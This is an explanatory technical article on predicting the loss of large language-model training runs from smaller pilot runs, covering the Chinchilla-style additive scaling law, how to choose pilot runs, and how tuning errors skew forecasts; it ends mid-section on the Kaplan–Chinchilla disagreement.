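# Can AI agents reliably extrapolate from small experiments to large training runs?

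## Predicting a large training run from small ones

Companies that build large language models base many design decisions on evidence from much smaller ones. A developer trains a series of small models, measures how well each performs, fits a curve to the results and uses it to predict how well a far larger model will perform. Researchers call the curve's equation a scaling law. The small runs are pilot runs, and the large run is the target run.

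*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gave the practice its present form. It reported that the error of models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters fell along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. People have done most of this forecasting since, but AI agents are now taking over parts of it. These agents are language models that plan, write and run code, and act on the results over many steps.

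### Loss and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss is the average of these errors over held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and a lower loss is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 2.53 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%.

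Some authors instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent. Either number is hard to interpret without knowing the text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) used to measure it. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, therefore compared 13 of its models on one fixed dataset from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

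Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). To process one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

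Target runs are far bigger. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs per training run, and many took far less, according to its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run at that ceiling would use as much compute as 830,000 copies of the billion-parameter run above. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a developer usually knows in advance how many chips it has and for how long, and can train a model of that size only once, so it cannot try several sizes and keep the best.

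Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, rather than the final run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model. A forecast therefore has to justify the cost of the pilot runs behind it as well as the cost of the run it informs.

### The additive law

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, popularized what is still the most widely used scaling law for language models. It writes the loss as a sum of three terms:

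L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore identify E with the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, because a network with N parameters does worse than the ideal predictor however well it is trained. The term B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the network is trained on only a sample of text and for a limited number of steps. A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties add up to the excess loss, which is the part that scaling can remove.

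Nothing in the theory supplies the five numbers. Developers estimate them from completed runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated them from 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, after finding that the published values fitted those runs badly:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For example, the billion-parameter run has N = 10⁹, so N^0.3478 is about 1,350 and the size penalty is 482.01/1,350 = 0.357. D is 2 × 10¹⁰, so D^0.3658 is about 5,863 and the data penalty is 2085.43/5,863 = 0.356. The loss is therefore 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530 nats.

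The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The first three runs use identical compute but divide it differently. Gopher and Chinchilla are two DeepMind models with roughly equal budgets.

| Run | N | D | C ≈ 6ND | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, much data | 0.1 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.796 | 0.153 | 2.766 |
| Worked example | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
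| Large model, little data | 10 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.160 | 0.826 | 2.803 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

These coefficients apply only to the training text, tokenizer, architecture and training method used in the pilot runs. A developer who changes any of these needs new pilot runs, and even the general shape of the scaling law may not carry over. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, concludes that scaling laws do not always hold across architectures and training strategies.

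### Dividing compute between size and data

The first three rows show why the division matters, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes this allocation as the core of the whole subject. The law gives the best division directly. With C fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger model lowers the loss by about 1% of α times the size penalty, and the lost tokens raise it by about 1% of β times the data penalty. At the best split neither direction offers a gain, so the two effects are equal:

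α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Combining this with ND = C/6 gives the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues published:

N_opt = G · (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) · (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the re-estimated coefficients, G is about 0.12, a is 0.513 and b is 0.487. For 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best model has 0.94 billion parameters and is trained on 21 billion tokens, almost exactly as in the worked example. For Chinchilla's budget, it has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues built. Both models use about 20 tokens per parameter.

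Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that ten times the compute should go toward a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data, whereas the re-estimated law gives 3.3 and 3.1 times. Developers followed the older advice for about two years, training models as different in size as GPT-3 and Gopher on the same 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their forecast by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much data. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

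By the law's own figures, the difference in loss is only 0.026 nats, but a run that split its compute optimally between parameters and data would have reached Gopher's loss of 2.000 with about half of Gopher's compute. The curve is nearly flat at this scale. Along the optimal split, the excess loss falls in proportion to C^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes only a third of it, and doubling Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 0.018 nats. A small error in predicted loss therefore corresponds to a large error in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

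### Three things people want to predict

The additive law predicts the loss of the target run. Developers use this prediction to decide how much compute to commit and how to divide it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

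Developers often care less about how well a large run will perform than about which of two methods to use. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, lists optimizers, datasets and model architectures among the choices that scaling laws can inform. Lourie and colleagues used small runs to study where in the network to put the layers that rescale its internal signals, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that placing these layers before each main operation works better as models grow. Comparing two methods is in one respect easier than forecasting the performance of one, because an error common to both curves cancels out. But the curves can cross. Suppose one method has an excess loss of 0.70 at pilot scale and loses 30% of it with each tenfold increase in compute, while its rival starts at 0.72 and loses 34%. After one tenfold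 increase, the rival has the lower excess loss (0.475 against 0.49), so a developer who kept the winner of the pilot runs would have picked the wrong method.

Pretraining loss only partly predicts what a model will be able to do. It does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and rewards a model for solving problems and behaving as intended. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning.

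Even within pretraining, the link between loss and capabilities is loose. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They also rely on a more encouraging finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. These findings are compatible because a developer can expect two such models at a loss of 2.0 to be alike without knowing what a model will do at a loss that no model has yet reached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same complaint about OpenAI's loss figures, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

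### The steps of the task, and what "reliably" means

Whichever prediction the developer wants, the work runs in roughly this order:

1. Choose the pilot runs: which sizes, how many tokens, which settings, and how much to spend.
2. Train and measure them, so that differences in loss reflect scale and not poor settings or chance.
3. Choose the functional form, that is, the shape of the equation. The additive law is one candidate among several.
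4. Fit the coefficients, and find out which other sets of coefficients match the pilot runs almost as well.
5. Extend the curve to the target run, and from there to a choice of method or a claim about capabilities if that is the aim.
6. Check the forecast against runs that played no part in the fit, before spending the compute.

The steps depend on one another. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two equations can agree on all the small runs but diverge sharply at larger scale, and that often only an expensive run can distinguish them. Someone who skimps on step 1 may therefore get an excellent fit at step 4 and see no sign that anything is wrong.

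AI agents already do much of the work involved in training models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company write research code and monitor training runs, though people still decide whether to scale a system up. An agent that runs the pilot experiments is also well placed to forecast the results of a large run, and a person who approves the run based on that forecast has delegated much of the decision to the agent. Meng and colleagues test agents on nearly the whole forecasting task. The agent picks runs from a priced list, sees their results, chooses a scaling law and submits it for scoring on larger runs it never saw.

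Such forecasts are reliable only if their errors are small enough for the decision at hand. Near Chinchilla's scale, an error of 0.01 nats in predicted loss corresponds to roughly 40% more or less compute. A forecast with that error might be good enough for setting a budget but useless for choosing between two methods whose losses differ by 0.005 nats.

The agent would also have to estimate its uncertainty accurately, so that results fall within its 80% confidence ranges about four times in five. Human experts have failed at this. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, when probably only 400 to 500 existed. The problem gets worse the further the agent extrapolates. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs divided optimally between model size and data, the re-estimated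 law gives an excess loss of only 0.06 nats, while the standard error on E alone is 0.03. Errors in the five coefficients can partly offset one another, but a single predicted number would not show any of this uncertainty.

Reliable extrapolation also requires severe failures to be rare, even if forecasts are good on average, because a developer who makes one target run depends on one forecast. Meng and colleagues count a forecast as worse than useless when its squared error is larger than that from guessing the average result of the hidden runs every time. When agents had to choose their own experiments, their forecasts got worse mostly because more of them failed in this way, while many of the others remained good.

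## Choosing which small runs to pay for

Much of a forecast's accuracy depends on which pilot runs the developer chooses, because no fitting method can recover a pattern that those runs never tested. The distance between the pilot runs and the target run matters, as does whether the pilot runs vary model size and training data independently.

### Distance from the target

Suppose that every run divides its compute optimally and that the developer already knows the irreducible loss E. The excess loss then falls as a power of compute, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of compute is a straight line. Each pilot run misses that line by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the developer fits a line to n pilot runs, the standard error of the forecast is

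SE(x\*) = σ √(1/n + (x\* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here x\* is the base-10 logarithm of the target run's compute, x̄ is the average log compute of the pilot runs, and Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each pilot run's log compute and x̄. The 1/n term comes from uncertainty about the line's height, which shrinks as the developer averages over more runs. The other term comes from uncertainty about the line's slope. An error in the slope causes a larger prediction error the further the developer extends the line, and spacing the pilot runs more widely reduces uncertainty about the slope.

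An agent might use three pilot runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, with 1% noise in excess loss, to predict a target run at 10²³. In log₁₀ compute, the pilot runs' average x̄ is 19, Sxx is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the target is 4 units from the average. The standard error is 1% × √(1/3 + 16/2), or about 2.9%. If the pilot runs are at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ instead, Sxx rises to 8 and the standard error falls to 1% × √(1/3 + 16/8), or about 1.5%. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' re-estimated law, the excess loss at 10²³ FLOPs is about 0.215 nats, so these errors are 0.006 and 0.003 nats, equivalent to roughly 17% and 9% of the target run's compute.

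Nearly all of this error comes from the slope. Dropping the run at 10¹⁹ from the first set would raise the standard error only from 2.89% to 2.92%. But the wider set takes nine times as much compute in total, because it includes a run at 10²¹. Spreading the runs downward instead, to 10¹⁶, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, takes slightly less compute than the first set and gives a standard error of 1.9%, even though the average of these runs lies further from the target.

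However, the formula assumes that E is known and the functional form is correct. Very small models may not follow the same line as larger ones, in which case the smallest runs make the forecast look more precise than it is. An error in E also biases the forecast. If the true losses follow the re-estimated law and the developer's E is 0.03 nats too low (about one standard error), the first set of pilot runs gives a forecast that is 0.014 nats too low, more than twice the error from noise. The developer could not detect this error from the pilot runs, because the middle one would be less than 0.2% off the fitted line, well within the 1% noise.

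### Runs that share one ratio

Developers often train all their pilot runs at the same number of tokens per parameter. About 20 is a popular choice because Hoffmann and colleagues recommend it for a single model. But using the same ratio for every run works badly for estimating the additive law. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasons in detail.

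If every run uses k tokens per parameter, then D = kN and the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(k^β · N^β)

Both penalties are now powers of N, so they rise and fall together. Published estimates of α and β are close to each other. If the two were equal, the penalties would merge into one:

L = E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = A + B/k^α

Pilot runs at three or more sizes are enough to determine E, ψ and α in this reduced law, but not A and B separately, because every pair of A and B values with the same ψ gives the same predicted losses.

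For example, let α and β both be 0.35 and let every pilot run use 20 tokens per parameter. One candidate law has A = 500 and B = 1,427, and another has A = 800 and B = 571. Both give ψ = 1,000, so they predict the same loss for every pilot run and for any larger run at the same ratio. But for a model with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the first predicts an excess loss of 0.51 nats and the second 0.63. The best ratio for a given compute budget also differs, at 20 tokens per parameter under the first law and about 0.4 under the second. A developer who trains at only one ratio therefore cannot tell whether that ratio is a good one.

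Real exponents differ slightly, so the ratio of the data penalty to the size penalty changes with model size. With the re-estimated coefficients and 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio falls from 1.08 at 10 million parameters to 1.00 at 1 billion. A fit can separate the two penalties only by using this small change, which noise easily hides.

Kricheli and colleagues measure the problem with a condition number. They start from a matrix J with one row per pilot run and one column per coefficient. Each entry is the rate at which that run's predicted loss changes with that coefficient. The column for A contains N^−α, and the column for B contains the same values multiplied by a constant and by N^(α−β). When α and β are close, N^(α−β) barely varies between runs, so the two columns are nearly proportional.

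The condition number is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ divided by the smallest. The largest eigenvalue corresponds to the combination of coefficients that the runs measure best, and the smallest corresponds to the one they measure worst. If the condition number is 100, the worst-measured combination is √100 = 10 times as uncertain as the best-measured one. The smallest eigenvalue depends on the part of B's column that no multiple of A's column can reproduce. The length of that part is proportional to α − β, and the eigenvalue is proportional to the square of that length, so the condition number grows in proportion to 1/(α−β)² as α approaches β.

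Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents differ by about 0.06. Even with that gap, Kricheli and colleagues calculate a condition number between 1,000 and 10,000 for A and B, using 14 small model sizes at a single ratio of D to N. When all five coefficients are free, the confidence interval for A is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ. The re-estimated exponents differ by only 0.018, which would make the condition number about 11 times larger, other things being equal. Switching to another common fitting criterion does not help, because the problem is that all the runs share one ratio. Adding a term that combines N and D makes the problem worse, because at a fixed ratio that term is also a power of N.

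None of this matters much if the target run will use the same ratio as the pilot runs, because the developer then needs only the reduced law.

### How much spread is enough

To separate the penalties, a developer needs runs at two or more ratios that are far enough apart. Kricheli and colleagues give a test that requires only the planned ratios and a value of β from earlier work. For each ratio k, calculate u = k^−β. The spread is sufficient if

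variance of u ≥ (1 + mean of u²)² / κ

where κ is the largest condition number the developer will accept for A and B. Kricheli and colleagues mostly use 100.

With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 give u = 0.432 and 0.187. The variance of u is 0.0151, which is above the threshold of 0.0123, so this plan passes. A plan with ratios of 20 and 100 fails because its variance is 0.0061, below its threshold of 0.0128. If every run uses the same ratio, the variance is zero and the plan fails, however many runs the developer buys.

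The test is only a first screen, since it treats the gap between α and β as negligible. Kricheli and colleagues recommend calculating the exact condition number for the planned sizes before training. For the ratios 20 and 100, this number is 80 on their ten training sizes, so that plan is acceptable after all. They suggest using two widely separated ratios, splitting the runs evenly between them and training the same range of sizes at each. A third ratio in between adds little precision, but it lets the developer check whether the equation holds there.

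They also applied the test to published work. Of 206 candidate papers, 24 fitted an equation in both N and D and had ratios they could recover. Eleven passed and 13 failed, three because they used a single ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues passed easily, as did Kaplan and colleagues. Gadre and colleagues, who studied models trained on unusually large amounts of data, passed narrowly with two ratios. The failures include Bhagia and colleagues' OLMo ladder, Hu and colleagues' MiniCPM project and Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide suite.

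| Study | Tokens per parameter | Approximate condition number | Passes at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.036 to 341 | 18 | Yes |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.03 to 56,000 | 48 | Yes |
| Gadre and colleagues | 20 and 320 | 94 | Yes |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 20, 40, 100 and 200 | 210 | No |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 to 60 | 330 | No |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 100 | Infinite | No |

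The exact count depends on conventions. If Kricheli and colleagues assume β = 0.28 for every study, 14 pass. Whether a study passes also doesn't settle whether its conclusions are right. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs pass, but their published coefficients fitted those runs badly. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the task loss of two larger models, at 385 and 571 tokens per parameter, to within 7%, even though their runs fail. Hu and colleagues' recommendation of 192 tokens per parameter is more worrying, because they drew it from runs at ratios of 10 to 60. Laws fitted to runs at a single ratio can also predict very badly. On Magnusson and colleagues' suite, a five-coefficient law in N and D missed its target models by 231% on average, while a simpler law in compute alone missed by 6.5%.

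Kricheli and colleagues tested how much the spread of tokens-per-parameter ratios matters by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5. The other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 dataset sizes, with ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. The researchers fitted four scaling laws to each set and used them to predict the same somewhat larger held-out runs. Fitting to the grid gave the smaller error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and cut the average error from 0.237 to 0.156. The laws fitted to the narrow set matched their own runs more closely, so a developer judging by quality of fit would have picked the worse forecast.

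The two sets also led to very different estimates of how large a model to train. In one pair of fits to the Wikipedia runs, the narrow set implied that with 1,000 times the compute, the model should be 12 times as large, while the grid implied 110 times. The grid's fit also put the irreducible loss at zero, which is implausible, so there is little reason to trust either estimate.

The 97.3% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 1,500 comparisons are 50 combinations of text, equation and number of passes over the data, each with 30 random starts of the fitting program, and the models are tiny. When Kricheli and colleagues turned to 984 fully trained runs from five public releases, some with billions of parameters, subsets with more varied ratios were more accurate only 47% of the time. However, none of those subsets had enough spread to pass the test at 100, so the comparison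 covered only inadequate designs. Across the five releases, a larger advantage in spread did go with a larger advantage in accuracy, but the relationship almost disappeared when they added five more releases that included partly trained models. The algebraic case against using one ratio is solid, but it is much less clear how much a developer gains at large scale by widening a set of runs that already varies somewhat.

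### Letting the current fits choose the next run

The variance of a forecast from any planned set of runs is approximately σ² jᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹j. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in each run's loss, j lists how much the target run's predicted loss changes with each coefficient, and each row of J lists the same quantities for one planned run. The formula accounts for both the distance and the direction of the target run from the planned runs, and the formula for a straight line is a special case. The calculation needs rough values for the coefficients but no losses from the planned runs, so a developer can compare sets of runs before paying for any of them.

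Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, build this idea into an algorithm called SL² (Scaling Laws, Spend Less), which buys pilot runs one at a time. The developer supplies a list of possible runs with their prices, the target runs to predict and an equation. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. **Buy some cheap runs.** It starts with the cheapest ones, about 2.5 for each coefficient in the equation, because it needs a first fit to work from.
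2. **Find the rival fits.** It fits the equation from 64 different starting points, which may lead to different sets of coefficients. It groups the fits that make similar predictions for the target runs, keeps the best of each group and gives more weight to those that match the completed runs well.
3. **Measure the uncertainty at the target.** This has two parts. One is the variance around each rival fit, and the other is the disagreement between the rivals' predictions.
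4. **Estimate what each remaining run would teach.** For every run on the list, it calculates the expected reduction in that uncertainty. A run scores well if its loss depends on the same poorly measured coefficients as the target's loss, or if the rival fits predict different results for it.
5. **Divide by cost.** It divides the expected reduction by the price raised to the power 0.4. A run that costs ten times as much must therefore promise about 2.5 times the reduction to get the same score.
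6. **Buy the run with the best score**, add its result, refit and repeat until the money runs out.

The power of 0.4 is a compromise. When Li and colleagues ignored cost, the algorithm spent small budgets on a few expensive runs and forecast badly. Dividing by the full cost led it to choose too many cheap runs and do worse at larger budgets.

Li and colleagues tested the method on eight collections of completed runs, revealing each result only when the algorithm paid for that run. The tasks included predicting loss from N and D and from learning rate and batch size. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average result of the target runs. They set scores below −1 to −1. The budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the total cost of the available runs in six tasks. In the other two, where runs had similar costs, the budgets were 20%, 35%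 and 50%. The table gives the average score over all eight tasks, then the score on just the task of predicting loss from N and D.

| Selection method | Average, 1% | Average, 5% | Average, 10% | N and D, 1% | N and D, 5% | N and D, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.89 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Best single fit (V-optimal) | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
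| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Choosing the cheapest runs first did worse on average than choosing at random, even though it yields many more runs. The distance formula would suggest this result, since the cheapest runs are close together and far from the target.

The V-optimal method, an older statistical technique, also chooses runs for what they reveal about the target runs, but it considers only the best fit so far. It came close to SL² at every budget and beat it on the N and D task at 1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing runs this way, and a smaller part from keeping track of rival fits. Li and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this, since removing the variance around each fit from the score usually worsened SL²'s results more than removing the disagreement between fits.

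Using every available run gave an average score of 0.71, which is lower than SL² achieved on most tasks with a tenth of the budget. Li and colleagues attribute this to imperfect equations. If small runs do not quite follow the same equation as large ones, a fit that includes many small runs will match them better but predict the target less accurately. Fitting only the cheapest half of the runs gave 0.32, while fitting only the most expensive half gave 0.61, so extending pilot runs to smaller sizes to save money can lead to worse predictions in practice.

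These results probably overstate how well the method would work for a new architecture. For six of the eight tasks, Li and colleagues used equations that already ranked at the top of a public leaderboard for the same data, and a developer with a new architecture would have no such list. Choosing runs carefully also cannot make up for a poor equation. On the task with learning rate and batch size, SL² scored only 0.22 at the 10% budget, and using all the data gave 0.04. Li and colleagues warn that the method may fail if performance changes abruptly beyond the range of the pilot runs. The method also plans only the next purchase, not how to spend the whole budget.

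### Checkpoints, sizes and the number of models

Choshen and colleagues collected the losses of 485 models that other people had already trained, from more than 40 families. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to these losses, usually predicting the largest model in a family from the smaller ones. They consider an error of 4% of the total loss about the best one can expect. This is a loose standard for some purposes, since at a loss of 2.0 it amounts to 0.08 nats, three times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

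Their clearest finding is that fitting the law to losses from checkpoints (records of a model's state partway through training) gave much better forecasts than using only the final losses. The exception was the first 10 billion tokens of each run, when the loss is erratic. Leaving them out reduced the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10% for some model families, including OPT and Pythia.

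Checkpoints also help with the one-ratio problem, because a model passes through many values of D while N stays fixed. The Pythia checkpoints that Choshen and colleagues used range from 0.87 to 4,284 tokens per parameter, and they pass Kricheli and colleagues' test with a condition number of 27. But a hundred checkpoints from one run provide far less information than a hundred separate runs, because they share the same random variation. A checkpoint can also have a different loss from a model trained to end at that point, because developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run. Choshen and colleagues treated this difference as negligible and found that including checkpoints still improved the forecasts.

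Pilot models closer in size to the target generally gave better forecasts, but the effect was weak and uneven. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to bring the error below 10%. Adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, because one unlucky run can skew the whole curve. Adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model had this effect, and cross-validation (predicting some of the runs from the rest) did not reveal the problem.

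For this reason, several small models can be a better use of the budget than one large one. Choshen and colleagues call five models a safe bet and suggest training them at different sizes instead of repeating one size with different random seeds. Each new size helps average out noise and adds information about the slope. They leave open how to space the sizes.

A developer can also train the target model itself for about 30% of its planned run and extrapolate from there. This avoids extrapolating across sizes but costs far more than most pilot programmes. Choshen and colleagues tried a much cheaper method, forecasting from a single smaller model with the values of A and α taken from a different model family. In the OLMo family, checkpoints from 1-billion-parameter models predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. The method failed for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model,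 with errors of 37% when forecasting from 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion.

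## Getting reliable measurements from small runs

Even a well-chosen set of pilot runs gives a poor forecast if the measured losses are misleading. A scaling law describes the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach on a given amount of data. Poor tuning raises a pilot run's loss above that value, and seed noise, the variation between repeats of the same run with different random numbers, can shift it in either direction. Averaging over repeats reduces the noise but doesn't correct for poor tuning, because every repeat has the same bad settings.

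Tuning means choosing the hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. Two of the most important are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, and the batch size, the amount of text that goes into each update. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of a run (warmup) and lower it toward the end (decay).

### How much tuning small models need

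Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning it takes to find a scaling law. They trained models of seven sizes and fitted the additive law to the four smallest, which had 4 to 34 million parameters. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to guide their choice of method, and kept the largest, with 268 million, for the final test. At each size they drew hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest.

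They then compared fits based on different amounts of tuning. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the losses were still too erratic for a reliable fit. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it predicted the larger models' losses accurately only at 256. A fit to the full search typically missed the largest models' losses by 0.0045 bits per character, or about 0.012 nats per token if a token averages four characters.

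Other choices affected only the law's precision. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Picking the best configuration separately for each amount of training data halved the squared error on the test models, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%, but the law was recognizable without either.

Small models need a lot of searching because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random configurations therefore gives a 28% chance of finding at least one this close to the best loss at the smaller size, and a 73% chance at the larger. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes 16 tries. Even a margin of 0.1 bits per character is loose, since it is roughly 0.28 nats per token, about ten times the predicted difference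 in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

Lourie and colleagues also calculated how quickly random search approaches the best achievable loss. Near the optimum, the loss rises roughly quadratically, and only a few combinations of hyperparameters affect it much. They call the number of these combinations the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. After M random tries in this region, the expected gap to the best achievable loss is proportional to M^(−2/γ). A gap that takes about 14 tries to reach when γ is 1 takes 100 when γ is 2 and about 860 when γ is 3. Their estimates of γ fall toward 1 as models grow.

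The calculation ignores seed noise and counts only the tries that land in the quadratic region. For fully trained models, Lourie and colleagues took this region to contain the best 8% of configurations at 4 million parameters and the best half at 134 million. The theory also predicts how the losses of the best configurations should be distributed. If the observed losses do not follow that distribution, the search has probably missed the optimum.

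If training data grows in proportion to model size, trying 256 configurations at all four of the fitting sizes takes about a third as much compute as a single billion-parameter run. That run takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### How uneven tuning tilts the curve

If poor tuning raised the excess loss by the same percentage at every size, the fitted line would be too high but have the right slope. When the percentage is larger for smaller models, the line falls too steeply, and the forecast can be too low even though every measurement was too high.

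In the earlier example, the pilot runs use 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, the target is 10²³, and E is known. The logarithm of the forecast excess loss is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the three measured excess losses, with weights of −5/3, 1/3 and 7/3. Measuring the smallest run's excess loss 1% too high lowers the forecast by about 1.7%, while the same error in the largest run raises it by about 2.3%. The table shows how four patterns of tuning error change the forecast.

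| Tuning error at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs | Error in forecast excess loss | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 4%, 4% | 4.0% too high | +0.009 |
| 4%, 2%, 1% | 3.5% too low | −0.008 |
| 4%, 0%, 0% | 6.3% too low | −0.014 |
| 0%, 0%, 4% | 9.6% too high | +0.021 |

In the second row, the developer would need about 22% more compute than planned to reach the predicted loss. The developer couldn't detect this error from the fit, because the middle run would be only 0.3% off the line.

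The last row shows what can happen if a developer tunes the smallest model and reuses its settings for the others. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) found in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* that the best learning rate falls by about 60% for each tenfold increase in model size if the amount of data stays the same. They fitted equations for the best learning rate and batch size to models with up to 1 billion parameters, then applied them to one with 1.7 billion. The predictions missed the best values found in their search by an average of 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. This may be close enough, since larger models are less sensitive to their settings.

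Skipping learning rate decay can cause the opposite error, making the curve too shallow. In Ajroldi and colleagues' experiments, decay accounted for about 79% of the compute, so skipping it would save most of the compute, but decay lowered the loss more in larger models. It also changed which settings worked best. The best learning rate for the final loss was up to four times the best one before decay, so a developer who tunes on runs without decay may choose the wrong value.

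Lourie and colleagues used the same kind of weights to decide how to divide a tuning budget between model sizes. Their example has four sizes, each using four times as much compute per run as the one before, and the target is one step beyond the largest. The largest size should get about 20% fewer tries than the next largest, but roughly three times as much compute in total. They have not yet tested this plan in practice.

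### The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement

Errors of this kind contributed to the best-known dispute about scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50. This difference becomes large over a long extrapolation. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the Kaplan formula gives a model with about 820 billion parameters, almost 12 times as many as Chinchilla has.

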